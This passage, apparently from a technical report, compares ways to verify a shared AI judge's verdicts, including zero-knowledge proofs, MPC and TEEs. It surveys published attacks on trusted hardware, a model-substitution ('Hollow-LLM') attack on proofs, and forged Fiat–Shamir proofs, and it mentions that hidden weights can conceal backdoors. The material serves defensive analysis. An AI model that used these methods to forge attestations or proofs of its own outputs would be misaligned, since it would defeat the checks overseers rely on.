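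The first and last chunks are always among the seven, so five random picks cover the other 45. If one of those 45 is false, the sample includes it 11% of the time. One false chunk may be enough to change a verdict, because the operator can alter the data at that point and compute everything afterwards honestly. An operator who can keep trying until the sample misses the false chunk is even more likely to avoid detection. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, so Lim and Yong want the random choice to come from outside.

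A proof for Llama-2-70B took 1,259 seconds on a CPU machine with 2 TB of memory and covered five of 163 chunks. If a single chunk were false, the proof would have a 1.9% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same kind of cheating.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a lighter check, in which the operator commits to every intermediate value and reveals only those along a path through the network. On Llama-2-7B, commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4 milliseconds. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model and 2.36 seconds to verify the proof. The lighter proof was larger, at 3.4 MB compared with zkLLM's 183 KB, and it leaves most of the computation unchecked.

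FlashProve-Next also checks only a sample of the computation. Song says that at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass, and that the guarantee does not cover small changes to the output. The method is designed to catch a company that quietly substitutes a cheaper model to save money. The threat that matters to the 200 markets is instead an operator who does all the computation and then changes "No" to "Yes". Even with sampling, proofs are still slow to generate. One for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds on a GPU.

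### Multi-party computation and encryption

In February 2026, Pal and colleagues tested a check based on multi-party computation (MPC). Using an MPC system called SIGMA, they verified one pass of Llama-2-7B about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method in their comparison. Proofs may now be faster than MPC, because Sable and FlashProve are more than 40 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token. MPC still has the advantage of hiding the question from the operators.

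A shared AI would ideally have its operators in distant data centres, but MPC would probably run more slowly there than in a single building because the operators have to exchange so many messages. SIGMA's 15-fold advantage does not apply to homomorphic encryption, where the overhead comes from arithmetic on encrypted numbers.

| Method | Time | Extra computation | Largest model shown | What stays secret |
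|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE on B200 GPUs | Close to normal speed | 1–3% when well configured, up to 39% when not | Qwen3.5-397B | Weights and questions, from the operator |
| Deterministic inference with reruns (EigenAI) | Immediate answer, final after the challenge window | 1.8%, plus a full run for each check | Not named | Nothing from the operator |
| Proof of a whole reply (Sable) | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 50–90 times | Qwen3-32B | Nothing |
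| Proof of one token (FlashProve) | 223 s for 24 prompts | 71–93 times | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | Weights, from the client |
| Proof of random chunks (Lim and Yong's system) | 1,259 s for five of 163 chunks | 22% of a full proof for seven of 47 chunks | Llama-2-70B | Nothing guaranteed |
| MPC check (SIGMA) | A fifteenth of a zero-knowledge proof in early 2026 | Mostly messages between operators | Llama-2-7B | Questions, unless the operators collude |

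### Limits of the comparison

Almost every figure comes from people who built the system or have an interest in it, each using their own hardware. Wang says that zkLLM and zkGPT can't be compared directly on the same machine because neither has public code. That seems to be wrong about zkLLM, since *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports running zkLLM's published code. It took 388 seconds for a 7-billion-weight model, which fits well with zkLLM's own figure of 803 seconds for 13 billion weights. This rare case of one team timing another's prover suggests that zkLLM's figure was reported honestly.

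Some published numbers are projections, not measurements. Wang's 68 seconds for one block of GPT-2, for instance, relies on another company's figures for GPU speed-ups.

Like Sable and FlashProve, Lim and Yong's system runs a whole-number version of the model. A fast proof is of little use if that version makes worse judgments than the original. Early on, Lim and Yong's software represented a central part of TinyLlama with only 12 bits, and the model produced nonsense. With about 24 bits, its next token matched the original model's 85% of the time. A TEE avoids this problem because it runs the ordinary model.

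Solberg's timings also don't cover long reasoning. The timed replies were only 16 tokens long, after prompts of thousands of tokens. Total length determines most of the running time, so the timings should hold for longer replies if the total length is the same. But a sequence of 32,000 tokens ran out of memory on the 96 GB GPU. A judge that searches the web and reasons over what it finds could easily exceed that length.

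The proved models are also well behind the best available. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and Llama 4 Maverick from April 2025. The owner of a frontier model would have to build and test a whole-number version before proving it, whereas running the same model in a TEE mostly requires suitable GPUs and patched software. Anyone who wants the strongest judge for the 200 markets today therefore has to rely on trusted hardware, and on its ability to withstand an operator who can open the machine.

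## Laboratory attacks on trusted hardware

An operator who can open the machine can break nearly every server TEE that Intel and AMD sell, using about $50 to $1,000 of extra equipment. Academic teams demonstrated this in the laboratory four times between September 2025 and September 2026. An attack in 2022 needed no special equipment and exposed a weakness in how networks use TEEs, which is that many machines hold the same key.

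### One master key for a whole network

Secret Network is a blockchain whose smart contracts keep their data private. Its computers, called nodes, run the contracts inside SGX enclaves, and every enclave holds a copy of one master key, the "consensus seed". In *SoK: SGX.Fail* (2022), Stephan van Schaik, Alex Seto and colleagues describe how they obtained the seed using their own server.

Researchers attacked Secret Network using ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in some Intel processors that exposes enclave data to whoever controls the machine's software. They registered a server as a node without the roughly $35,100 that a node needs to validate transactions, but registration still put the network's seed in the server's enclave. In The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022), Andrew Miller, one of the researchers, said they had evaluated the network and "ended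 up finding the master decryption key". By extracting the seed, they could decrypt the internal state of every contract on the network, though for ethical reasons they tested this only on their own transactions. They also extracted the server's attestation key, which let them run enclaves on AMD, ARM or Apple processors and pass them off as genuine Intel ones.

The flaw had been public since August 2022. Intel first planned for attestation to reject unpatched machines by March 2023, then moved the date up to November 2022, or January 2023 for some servers. Van Schaik and colleagues tracked six SGX flaws across six motherboard makers and found that it took about 52 days for half of the makers' products to get a fix. A network must therefore either exclude unpatched machines, losing many of its members for weeks, or accept them and let attackers in.

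Secret Network stopped accepting the vulnerable machines. But its design made the seed hard to change, and even a new seed couldn't protect anything users had encrypted under the old one. A shared AI could easily repeat this mistake, since dstack, for example, gives every approved machine the same signing key.

### Why encrypted memory gives secrets away

Intel can patch a flaw like ÆPIC Leak, but the attacks of 2025 and 2026 exploit how server TEEs encrypt memory, which Intel can't change in chips it has already sold. The original SGX, made for personal computers, had stronger protection but covered at most 512 MB of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up some of that protection to cover as much as 1 TB on servers. Two of the resulting weaknesses matter here.

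One weakness is deterministic encryption, which means the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. Suppose a shared AI writes every verdict to one place in memory. An attacker who taps the wires to the memory opens a market whose answer is obviously "Yes" and sees that the verdict is encrypted as 9F3C. The attacker still can't decrypt anything, but can recognise every other "Yes" written there.

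Digital signatures are vulnerable to the same trick. To sign a message with hash h, the processor uses its secret key d and a fresh random number k. The signature contains two numbers, r and s, that satisfy

s × k = h + r × d

In a small example, d = 7, k = 5, h = 20 and r = 3, working modulo 101. The right side of the equation is 20 + 3 × 7 = 41, so s must be 89, because 89 × 5 = 445, which leaves a remainder of 41 when divided by 101. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can find d from r, s and h alone. But anyone who learns k can multiply 89 by 5 to get 41, subtract 20 and divide by 3 to recover the secret key, 7.

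The signing software splits k into small pieces and looks up each piece in a table of precomputed values. The table is encrypted in memory, but an attacker can record each entry's encrypted form when the software fills the table and recognise it when the software uses that entry. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key this way by watching the software produce a single signature.

The other weakness is that the processor can't check freshness, meaning whether the data it decrypts is the latest version. An attacker can therefore restore old data or prevent new data from being stored.

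### WireTap and Battering RAM

Both attacks place an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module. They became public on 30 September 2025 and worked on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory.

WireTap, a passive attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, exploits deterministic encryption to extract an SGX attestation key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by a researcher at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the cost at under $1,000 and the time at under 45 minutes. The WireTap team demonstrated the attack on four blockchain networks. On Secret Network's test version, the team joined with a forged attestation and received the consensus seed, three years after the first warning. The WireTap paper recommends that networks restrict who can join as a trusted node.

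Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer to interfere with memory traffic. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory. Then, at the flip of a switch, it redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). On SGX, the team could read and change protected memory. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the team recorded the encrypted launch measurement of an honest virtual machine and replayed it while a malicious one was starting, as Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains. AMD's security processor then signed a report that identified the malicious machine as the honest one.

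The parts for the Battering RAM interposer cost less than €50. KU Leuven (2025) suggests that maintenance staff or a government agency could install it in a data centre, and says that the attack leaves no trace.

### TEE.fail and the GPU

Keysight noted on 22 October 2025 that neither attack applied directly to DDR5, the newer generation of memory, or to Intel TDX. On 28 October, Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail, which extended WireTap's method to both.

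An earlier estimate put the cost of tapping server memory at about $170,000, but the TEE.fail team did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker must also control the server's operating system to direct the target data to the memory module being observed. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes, while the Ritual researcher says about 15. In either case, a dishonest technician could carry out the attack during a visit.

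The team extracted the hardware-specific key that certifies attestation keys on an Intel server rated "UpToDate", the highest level of trust, by Intel's own checks. With this key they could sign a report about any code. They forged a TDX report with nonsense measurements, and it passed the checks of Automata, a company that verifies attestations on blockchains, on a test network.

NVIDIA's confidential mode failed without an attack on the GPU. The client relies on measured code in the virtual machine to check the GPU, but if an attacker can forge the virtual machine's report, that code may not be there. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer, presented it as their own and ran a language-model service with no TEE protection. That service used dstack, and the attack defeats TDX's guarantees for any application built on dstack. Including the GPU's evidence in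 the Intel-signed statement, as PAL\*M does, wouldn't help because the attacker can forge that signature too.

The same equipment worked on AMD's Zen 5 processors, where the researchers extracted signing keys from software running in a protected virtual machine. AMD's feature for hiding encrypted memory from the hypervisor doesn't stop someone from reading the encrypted data on the memory wires. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim made for EnclaveX that a system on TDX can withstand memory probing.

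### DDRop

Until September 2026, interposers on DDR5 could only observe memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a board that makes the memory module discard a write without alerting the processor, so the old data stays in place and still looks genuine. The researchers compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

The parts for DDRop cost $159 and take minutes to install. DDRop runs the memory at full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow it down, which an alert administrator might notice. After one visit to install the parts, the attacker does everything else in software.

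On TDX, trusted firmware controls the tables that decide which parts of memory a virtual machine can reach. When the firmware sets up a new table, it first fills it with blank entries. DDRop drops those writes, and the table keeps entries that the attacker left there earlier. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this in two ways:

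- They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The hypervisor then copied the victim's unencrypted memory and put everything back, so the victim's attestation looked unchanged. A client that had carefully checked for debug mode beforehand would notice nothing.
- They started a malicious virtual machine and overwrote its launch measurement with that of an approved one. Intel's hardware then signed a valid report for the wrong code.

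TDX's optional stronger memory protection blocks the debug attack, but it doesn't prevent the false measurement, because the malicious virtual machine changes data encrypted under its own key. This matters for a shared AI because the operator usually starts the virtual machine.

### Attacks without opening the server

Some attacks in 2026 needed only control of the server's software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers ran their own code on the security processor of AMD's EPYC Milan chips and read the root secret behind their attestation keys. Anyone with the secret can calculate the signing key for the newest firmware version, so a machine running old, vulnerable firmware can pass as fully updated.

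Mior, an attack from ETH Zurich, corrupts the table that records who owns each page of memory on AMD processors. While the server starts, the attacker diverts the security processor's writes to another device, such as a graphics card. The security processor finds the right values on that device and reports no error, but the real table stays partly empty. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own page, says that a malicious hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that reading and writing memory worked in all 1,000 attempts on a Zen 5 server. Skyfall, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, makes a virtual machine fail to start and then reads the data left behind in the processor, which allowed the team to recover a disk-encryption key.

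| Attack | Target | Access needed | Special equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX.Fail (2022) | SGX nodes of Secret Network | Control of one node's software | None | The network's master key |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX with DDR4 | Physical | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Brief physical access | Under €50 | Read and write access on SGX, a false launch measurement on SEV-SNP |
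| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical, plus the operating system | Under $1,000 | The key that certifies Intel attestation keys, and signing keys on AMD |
| Attack on EPYC Milan (2026) | SEV-SNP | Software only | None | The root secret behind attestation keys |
| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | One brief visit, plus the hypervisor | $159 | A victim's memory and a false launch measurement on TDX |
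| Mior (2026) | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and BIOS, the server's start-up firmware | A device such as a graphics card | Read and write access, false attestation reports |
| Skyfall (2026) | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | None | Register contents and a disk-encryption key |

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD don't dispute the physical attacks. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its server memory encryption offers limited secrecy against physical attackers and no protection against changed or replayed data. Intel therefore didn't register the attacks as vulnerabilities. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

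Chipmakers repair software flaws. AMD released firmware against Mior and Skyfall in August 2026 and scheduled further updates for November and December. Mior falls within AMD's own threat model, which treats the BIOS as untrusted. But no update can repair the memory encryption, so a server vulnerable to TEE.fail stays vulnerable as long as it is in use.

The makers' reply is reasonable for a large cloud company. The Ritual researcher says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An attack with an interposer there would involve several people and could ruin a business worth billions. The researcher worries more that a government could order a cloud company to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer. The company controls the firmware and network around every TEE.

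The reply fails for a network whose operators own their machines, because anyone running a server at home can keep an interposer installed for months. An operator could use $159 worth of parts to decide a $50,000 market, which would return more than 300 times their cost. A stake deters this only if someone catches the operator, and a forged report looks exactly like a real one. Watchers who rerun the model could still catch a false verdict, but only on a public question.

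Intel advises anyone who relies on a TEE to understand how the machine is physically protected. This is sensible, but a remote client can't learn that from ordinary attestation. Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain networks rely on the hardware for more than its makers promise, because they let any machine with a valid attestation join, wherever it is.

### How one key exposes both data and answers

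A broken TEE can reveal secrets, produce false answers or do both. Skyfall, for example, only reads data. Stealing an attestation key does more damage, because other parts of the service use attestation to decide whom to trust. In a service built like dstack, an attack could go as follows:

1. The attacker extracts the key from a server at home.
2. On an ordinary computer, the attacker forges a report that contains the measurement of the approved code.
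3. The key service accepts the report and sends the keys for decrypting stored data and signing verdicts.
4. The attacker reads the confidential invoices and signs "Yes" where the model said "No".

The attacker never has to touch the honest replicas. Their hardware can be in perfect condition while someone else signs in their name.

A network can limit the damage from false answers better than the damage from stolen secrets. It can compare answers from several operators, and one honest operator is enough to reveal that something is wrong. But adding operators puts secrets at more risk, as the Ritual researcher points out, because every operator with a full copy is another place to steal them from.

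Suppose that ten operators run the shared AI and each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one of them leaks the invoices is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If the contract instead requires six matching verdicts, each signed with a separate key, the chance that the attackers control six operators is about 1 in 360,000. With a common signing key, it is 40% again. (One stolen attestation key could also let a single person pose as six operators, unless the network counts each processor only once.)

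Recovery also differs, because anyone can later recompute a public verdict and correct it if the money is still locked up, but nobody can make a leaked invoice secret again. Secret Network is an example of how long this problem can last. In 2025, Chuang and colleagues got its master key again, this time directly from a node's enclave without forging any attestation. Secret Network had responded to WireTap by saying that data and funds were safe because it had already tightened its rules for joining. Those rules keep out strangers with forged reports, but an operator who has already been admitted still has the key inside a machine they may be able to open.

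### Proving where a machine is

If guards are the real defence, a client needs evidence that the machine is in a guarded data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the cloud company's signature to the chip maker's. The scheme uses a TPM, a small security chip that records which software a server loaded at startup. The cloud company certifies the TPM's key, and the client requests a signed statement from the TPM and another from the TEE.

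Asking for both isn't enough, because an operator can relay the request. The operator runs the protected virtual machine on a server at home and forwards only the TPM's part to an honest machine in the cloud. The client receives two genuine signatures and believes that they come from one place. Rezabek and colleagues call this a "mix-and-match" attack. To prevent it, their design ties the statements together:

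1. When the server starts, Intel's hardware records the host's software in the TPM.
2. A signing key becomes available only if this record matches the approved software.
3. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key into its own Intel-signed report.
4. The client sends a fresh random number, receives both statements and checks that the number, the key and the start-up measurements agree.

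Using a formal model of TEEs, the researchers proved that, under their assumptions, the protocol is as good as an ideal TEE with access to its own location, even when all the host's software is malicious. Their prototype runs on Intel servers at Google Cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP doesn't yet record enough for the protocol about software that loads after launch. The full guarantee requires renting a whole server, because with an ordinary virtual machine the cloud company runs the TPM in software and the client has to trust it to do so honestly.

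The proof holds only if nobody can forge the chip's signatures, and TEE.fail makes forging them possible. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could perhaps rent an honest cloud server to supply the TPM's statement, then forge the processor's report to match. A network can prevent this by checking which processor the Intel key belongs to. Each processor's identifier appears in the certificate that comes with its reports. According to Flashbots, a company that builds software for Ethereum, Google now offers a public registry where clients can look up whether an identifier belongs to one of its servers. This check would catch a key stolen from a server in someone's garage, but not one stolen from a server inside Google's data centre.

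Intel has announced a more general method, Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. When the Ritual researcher assessed it, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and AMD had announced nothing similar.

An industry alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, uses human witnesses to confirm that a machine is where its owner says it is. This needs no help from the cloud company, but someone has to check every processor. A witness can vouch only for the day of the visit, and DDRop takes minutes to install. zkVerify (2025), a member, announced in December that a sixth machine would follow in the coming weeks. A version based on the TPM method and one with continuous monitoring were still only planned when the Ritual researcher reviewed them.

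### Who still gets to join

The attacks changed how networks admit operators. Chuang and colleagues had attacked BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum, and showed that a malicious operator could steal its secrets and trade ahead of its users. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, replied that the team had attacked a laboratory copy. The real service accepts only approved operators in vetted clouds and also checks their network addresses. The two accounts are compatible because the attack works on machines that the operator can open, and BuilderNet does not admit such machines.

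According to the Ritual researcher, every network that published a response either already had controls beyond attestation or added them. Secret Network now automatically admits machines on Microsoft's cloud, because Microsoft's signature shows where they are, and requires approval for other machines.

For a shared AI, this trades one kind of trust for another. If all its operators rent servers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, those three companies can inspect the hardware, obey a government order or switch everything off. A reader of the Ritual researcher's post asked whether the conclusion was that TEEs don't work and people should trust the big clouds. The researcher answered that TEEs fail when the attacker has the physical machine, and that many smaller hosting companies could eventually provide statements of ownership. This is a fair defence of TEEs in general, but it helps little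 with a project meant to avoid depending on a few companies, at least until those smaller companies take part.

A known location also offers limited protection against the cloud company's own software. The researcher cites BadAML, a 2025 attack in which the host hides code in the start-up tables it normally supplies to a server. The protected virtual machine runs this code, which can change the machine's private memory. Intel's TDX can include the tables in its measurements, but at the time of the review Google didn't publish signed reference values for them, so clients had nothing to compare the measurements with.

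### Several vendors, newer keys and better memory

Running replicas on both Intel and AMD hardware and requiring them to agree would stop an attack such as Mior, which works only on AMD. It does less against interposers, since TEE.fail and DDRop affect both makers. The attacker has to break two machines instead of one, but the second set of attack equipment costs no more than the first. Using both makers also weakens secrecy if every replica holds a full copy of the data, because a flaw in either maker's chips could then expose it. Splitting the data between the two with MPC would force the attacker to break both, but MPC makes computation slower.

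Short-lived keys limit how much one theft reveals. If the service changes its encryption key every day and destroys the old one, a thief who breaks in on Friday can't read Monday's invoices. Secret Network had no such protection in 2022. However, changing keys doesn't shut out a thief who still has a working attestation key, because the thief can get Saturday's key the same way an honest replica does. The network would also have to identify the compromised processor and exclude it.

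Removing the cause would require new memory encryption that makes repeated data look different each time and detects old data, without slowing a server with 1 TB of memory too much. Chuang and colleagues say that this needs further research and expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. The stronger mode of TDX is worth switching on because it stops Battering RAM's redirected addresses and DDRop's debug attack, but TEE.fail can still read data in this mode and DDRop can still fake a launch measurement. The Trustless TEE Initiative, launched by Flashbots, aims to produce chips that resist attackers with physical access. One of its projects, due to take four years, is a signing chip that derives its key from tiny variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations.

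The 200 markets can protect their public questions now, without better chips, because a Sable proof costs only cents and a stolen attestation key doesn't help anyone forge one. The supplier with a confidential invoice has no equally cheap alternative. Until the memory improves, that supplier has to decide whether it trusts the people who can reach the server.

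## How proofs have failed or proved too little

A proof can pass every check and still mislead traders in the 200 markets. It may prove a weaker claim than they assume, or a mistake in the proof system may let false claims through. Someone may also find a faster way to solve the mathematical problem that makes forgery hard. Researchers have produced an example of each since the start of 2025.

### A small model inside a large one

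When the weights are hidden, the operator can commit to any weights that fit the declared architecture. Gong and colleagues describe a "Hollow-LLM" attack, in which the operator chooses weights that make a large declared model give exactly the same answers as a small one. The operator then runs the small model to answer questions. Because the answers match, the operator can still produce a valid proof for the large model when an auditor asks for one.

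One version of the attack adds layers. Each layer of a language model adds its own result to the data it receives:

new data = old data + F(old data)

If all the weights in F are zero, F adds nothing and the data passes through unchanged. Adding six such layers to a 6-layer model therefore produces a 12-layer model with the same output.

The other version makes the model wider by copying its internal state. If the small model's state at some point is (1, 3), the wide model's is (1, 3, 1, 3). Language models regularly rescale such lists by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Both lists have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become (−1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1), and the copies still match. The operator arranges the weights so that the copies never mix and the output layer uses only one of them.

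Some models use the same table of numbers to read tokens and to score the next one. In these models, two copies would double every score and change the probabilities, so the operator halves the numbers before the scoring. Copying fails on models that mark word positions with fixed sine waves, because the proof's public rules calculate the waves for the full width, which doesn't produce two matching copies. Adding empty layers works on these models too.

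Gong and colleagues tried both versions together, using zkGPT's proof method. They declared a model with 12 layers and a width of 1,024 but ran one with 6 layers and a width of 512. This cut the time to read a prompt by 58% and the time to write each token by 68%, compared with running the declared model. The proofs did not reveal the substitution. They were the same size as the honest model's, 88.3 KB, and took almost exactly as long to make.

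That last result also limits what the operator gains from the fraud, because it still has to pay for large-model proofs. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as an answer and the operator proves every answer, a 68% saving on the answers cuts its total cost by just over 1%. The attack is therefore worthwhile only if auditors rarely ask for proofs.

The paper's reviewers also doubted the motive for exaggerating a model's size, because customers mostly judge a model by its answers. A big exaggeration might show in the quality of those answers, and a small one might save little. Gong and colleagues reply that small savings add up for a large service. They also found that two cryptocurrency companies, Ledger and CoinGecko, describe these proofs in their glossaries as certifying a model's size.

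### Does a market need the work or the model?

The 200 markets only need answers from the agreed model. With public weights, the commitment identifies that model, which is why Gong and colleagues exclude this case from their attack. An operator who then finds a faster way to get identical answers doesn't harm traders.

If the weights are private, traders need some other reason to trust the model, and its size is a poor one. A proved test score, as in zkLLMPoT, is better because a hollow model scores exactly as well as the small model inside it. The attack matters more if payment depends on size, for instance if a DAO pays operators by the number of weights they claim to run.

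Gong and colleagues considered requiring a proof that the layers aren't all zeros. This would add a lot of computation, and an attacker could probably find non-zero weights that do equally little. They also suggest using a TEE, which could force the operator to run all 12 layers, but the answers would still be the small model's. Hidden weights can also conceal worse problems than a small model, such as a backdoor, and the proof would still pass.

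### A valid proof of a false statement

The security argument for the Fiat–Shamir method treats its hash as perfectly random. In *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green warns that such idealised models sometimes create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. Earlier examples of such failures involved protocols that researchers had designed to fail. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) instead attacked a standard protocol that developers have used in practice. The protocol builds on GKR, which applies sumcheck layer by layer.

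Their attack uses a program that calculates the hash itself, so the program can work out in advance where the client will check. Here is a simplified version. A program outputs two numbers, a and b, and the operator falsely claims that both are 0. The client checks the claim at a position q, where the formula for the output gives

(1 − q) × a + q × b

Suppose the hash sets q to 3. A program that has already calculated q can output 3 and 2, because −2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 0. The real output and the false claim agree at the one position the client checks, so the operator can complete the rest of the proof honestly.

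Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that, for any program and any chosen output, an attacker can write a second program that always behaves like the original but for which the attacker can "prove" the chosen output. Testing can't reveal this because the two programs give the same results, so someone has to read the code.

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but highly contrived, and doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks. For a shared AI, his assessment seems right as long as the operator doesn't write the program. A language model consists mainly of matrix products and table lookups and doesn't need to calculate a hash, so a reviewer should notice if the program does. The markets should be more suspicious of an operator who offers a faster "equivalent" version of the agreed program.

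Recursive proofs, which are proofs about other proofs, deserve extra care because the program being proved is a verifier, and a Fiat–Shamir verifier has to calculate the hash. The smaller proof planned for Sable is one example. A reviewer can't rule out the attack on such a proof just by checking that the program contains no hash, though this doesn't mean that anyone can forge it. Green also singles out recursive proofs as important to the subject in *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*.

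### Mistakes in the code

Programmers can also break a sound method by hashing too little. If the hash in the earlier matrix example leaves out the answer, C, the operator knows the vector before choosing C and can give a wrong answer whose errors cancel, such as one with the bottom row (45, 49). Cryptographers call this mistake weak Fiat–Shamir and have found it in many modern proof systems.

Another common mistake is to leave out a rule that ordinary software applies automatically. A model that uses whole numbers often has to divide by its scale and drop the remainder, so with a scale of 10, 47 becomes 4. The proof must check both that 47 = 10 × 4 + 7 and that the remainder is between 0 and 9. Without the second check, if the proof uses arithmetic modulo 101, an operator could claim a result of 9 with a remainder of 58, because 10 × 9 + 58 = 148, which is 47 modulo 101. Any other result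 would also pass with a suitable remainder. If the check were missing where the model scores "Yes" against "No", the operator could choose the verdict.

Such mistakes are easy to miss because honest answers still pass, so developers have to test whether dishonest ones fail. A computer-checked protocol like FlashProve's rules out mistakes in the design but not in the running code.

If the question and the weights are public, rerunning the whole-number model would expose a forged proof, whatever made the forgery possible. The market would have to wait long enough for this check before paying out.

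### The December 2026 findings

Even flawless code relies on what Allen and colleagues call "standard cryptographic assumptions", beliefs about which mathematical problems are too hard to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST chose those standards to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

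The US government had already responded on 2 December. The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* gave the official assessment that the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum methods. It also listed older methods they should look for, including most elliptic curves but not the larger P-384 and P-521.

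Many digital signatures use elliptic curves. Anyone can start at a known point on a curve, take a secret number of steps and publish the end point. Working out the number of steps from the end point is a discrete logarithm problem. For a 256-bit curve such as P-256, the best published methods need about 2¹²⁸ operations, far more than any computer can perform.

Experts disagree about what the NSA's list implies:

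- Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", since the list covers them but not RSA, another old method.
- Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that the NSA already recommended P-384 and large RSA keys, so he would expect the same list without any new attack.
- Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, finds it odd that the NSA still tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in old systems, because standard estimates rate it below P-256. Google's Chrome browser is also withdrawing trust from P-256 for certificates that vouch for other certificates, while still accepting 2,048-bit RSA.
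- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his post.

Chrome's decision makes Valsorda's reading more plausible than the list alone does. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance doesn't say anyone has broken or weakened the listed methods. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. All these comments predate the companies' own announcement, which doesn't settle the dispute. The resources an attack would need are also unknown, and for a shared AI they matter as much as which algorithm is attacked.

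### Which parts of a shared AI use older methods

| Part | Method | NSA advice, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel attestation | P-256 | Identify and move away |
| AMD and NVIDIA attestation | P-384 | Acceptable as a stopgap |
| Older TPMs | RSA-2048 or P-256 | RSA-2048 only where old systems need it |
| Ethereum accounts | A different 256-bit curve | Identify and move away |
| Very short proofs for smart contracts | Usually pairings, a technique that uses special elliptic curves | Identify and move away |

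The NSA wrote this advice for government systems, and a method's inclusion in the table doesn't mean it is broken. But if one did fail, the damage could be far greater than that from the laboratory attacks on TEEs. TEE.fail steals a key from a server that the attacker can physically open. Someone who could calculate private keys from public ones wouldn't need physical access to a server, and might obtain the root key that a chip maker uses to vouch for all its processors.

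Cost determines which attack is the more serious threat. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs tens of thousands of dollars at most, so a more expensive mathematical attack would add little risk to that key. An operator who can break into a server with $159 of parts has no reason to pay for a mathematical attack either. A distant attacker might, especially to get a root key that could control all $10 million.

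The proof system zkLLMPoT relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. If they became easy to compute, an operator could make a published commitment fit different weights and prove verdicts from a model that nobody had agreed to. The weights should still stay secret, because the random blinding terms make the commitment fit every possible set of weights equally well.

The NSA's examples don't include the hashes and error-correcting codes behind Sable and FlashProve. But blockchain developers often shrink large proofs like the ones these systems produce by wrapping them in a short one that uses pairings. That would bring back the older mathematics at the last step, where the contract determines who gets paid.

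### Moving to post-quantum methods

NIST's main replacements are ML-KEM, with which two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The underlying problem resembles solving equations with small errors in them. Suppose that the secret numbers are 3 and 5, and that someone publishes these two equations:

- 2a + 7b = 42 (the true total is 41)
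- 4a + 9b = 56 (the true total is 57)

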